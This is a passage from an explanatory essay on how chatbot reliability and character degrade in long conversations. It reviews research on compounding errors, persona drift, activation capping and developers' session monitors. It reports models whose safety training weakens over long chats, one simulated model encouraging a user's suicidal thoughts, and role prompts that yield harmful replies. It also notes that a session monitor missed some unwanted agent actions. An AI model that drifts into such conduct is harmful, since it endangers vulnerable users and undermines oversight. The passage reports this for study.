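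Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that errors do grow quadratically with length in some problems. They propose letting the imitator act, asking the human what to do in the situations it reaches, and training it on those answers too. Errors then grow only in proportion to length, if the human could recover from the imitator's mistakes within a few steps. For a chatbot, this would mean having people write good replies to conversations that have already gone wrong.

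The more favourable result from Foster and colleagues requires no such help, but it covers only people who always act the same way in the same situation. For people who vary, they show that quadratic growth can be unavoidable unless mistakes are easy to recover from. They also assume that the model can match the human exactly. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, drop this assumption and prove that any training method based on predicting one word at a time can then produce a model further from the human than the best available one, by a factor that grows at least in proportion to the length of the text. The less favourable results are the relevant ones for chatbots, because no chatbot matches human conversation exactly and people rarely reply the same way twice.

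### Putting errors into the history

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether a model's own mistakes cause further ones. They gave models a list of common words, each with a number attached. In every turn they named a word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but by turn 15 even the best model in this first test, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

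The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones and varied how many were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Very large models were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, so length alone no longer hurt them, but errors in the history still made them less accurate. Removing the earlier turns reduced this effect, as clearing the context was meant to do for Bing Chat.

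Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering were not affected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this training may direct a model toward correct results instead of likely continuations of the text. If so, it works partly by making the model less of an imitator, and using it on a model meant to copy a person would make the copy less accurate. However, the task was simple arithmetic, and a wrong sum is much easier to ignore than an argument with a user.

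### Starting again with the whole question

Conversations can also go wrong long before turn 15. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took 600 instructions for tasks such as coding and arithmetic and split each into pieces. In one problem, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to reach 60. In the split version, a simulated user first asks how long it will be before the boy is ready, then adds the other facts one message at a time.

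All 15 models did worse with the split version, scoring 39% lower on average. Their scores in good runs fell by only 16%, but the gap between good and bad runs of the same task more than doubled. The models tended to guess at missing details, answer too early and then rely on their wrong answers. The two reasoning models in the study, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others.

Further tests on four of the tasks, scored out of 100, separate the effect of the conversation from the effect of splitting the instruction:

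| How the model received the information | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces listed in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece at a time | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece at a time, then all of them repeated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

The last user message contains the same information in the second and fourth rows. The only difference is that an unsuccessful conversation comes before it in the fourth row, which lowers GPT-4o's score by about 14 points. A user whose chat has gone wrong will therefore usually do better to open a new one and state the whole question there. Bing's cap forced people to start again, but a limit of five turns would not have prevented this problem, which appeared in conversations of only two turns. Only a cap of one question would prevent it, and users could then not add a detail they had forgotten.

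Two later papers propose fixes that keep the conversation. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) argues that models can do the tasks but misread what users mean, and it recovers much of the loss by rewriting the user's messages before the model answers. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) train a model to answer an instruction split across several messages as it would answer the complete one. Small models trained this way reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance. Chen and colleagues report that even the leading models still did worse on split instructions in May 2026.

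### When the character changes

In the Bing conversations that made the news, the chatbot had stopped behaving like a search assistant. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which an older model, LLaMA-2-70B, drifted significantly from its assigned personality within eight rounds of talking to itself.

Lu and colleagues measured this kind of drift inside three more recent open-weight models. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded its internal activity. That activity varied mainly with how much the role resembled the ordinary assistant, so the researchers could use it to rate how assistant-like any reply was. They then ran 100 conversations on each of four subjects, each up to 15 turns long, with other models playing the users.

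The models stayed close to the assistant end in conversations about coding or writing, but drifted away from it when users talked about emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. The user's latest message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it moved from the previous reply. This suggests the subject matters more than the number of turns, although the latest message depends on what came before.

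A limit on turns is poorly targeted against this kind of drift. It ends long, harmless conversations about code, and a user can still push the model out of character immediately. Prompts that told the models to play a harmful role produced harmful replies 65% to 89% of the time, without a long conversation.

Lu and colleagues therefore tried limiting the model's internal activity instead. If $h$ is the activity at one layer of the network, $v$ the direction towards the assistant and $\tau$ a threshold taken from typical replies, they replace $h$ with

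$$h - v \cdot \min\big(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0\big)$$

The method leaves the model's activity alone while the model is in character and brings that activity back to the threshold when the model strays. In the two models tested, it reduced harmful replies to the role-playing prompts by nearly 60% with no overall loss on four tests of ability. It also worked in a simulated chat in which Llama 3.3 had ended up encouraging a distressed user's suicidal thoughts.

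### What developers do now

OpenAI acknowledged in an August 2025 post that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a chat grows longer (quoted in *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*). For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

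A short session limit could make this situation worse, because the earlier messages may be the only sign that a user is in danger. OpenAI has instead trained ChatGPT to make better use of them. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that in difficult test conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. It doesn't give the rates before or after, so the remaining failure rate is unknown. ChatGPT can now also carry short notes about serious risks from one conversation to the next, whereas Bing's limit cleared the context.

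A small cap on turns is impractical for models that work alone for hours or days. OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember helped them stay within those instructions for longer. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) also describes a monitor that reviews the whole session and can pause it until the user has looked at what the model is doing. When the company replayed a small set of earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged the ones they missed to be minor. Such a monitor can let a good session continue and stop a bad one early, but only if it distinguishes between them correctly, which Microsoft's turn counter didn't have to do.
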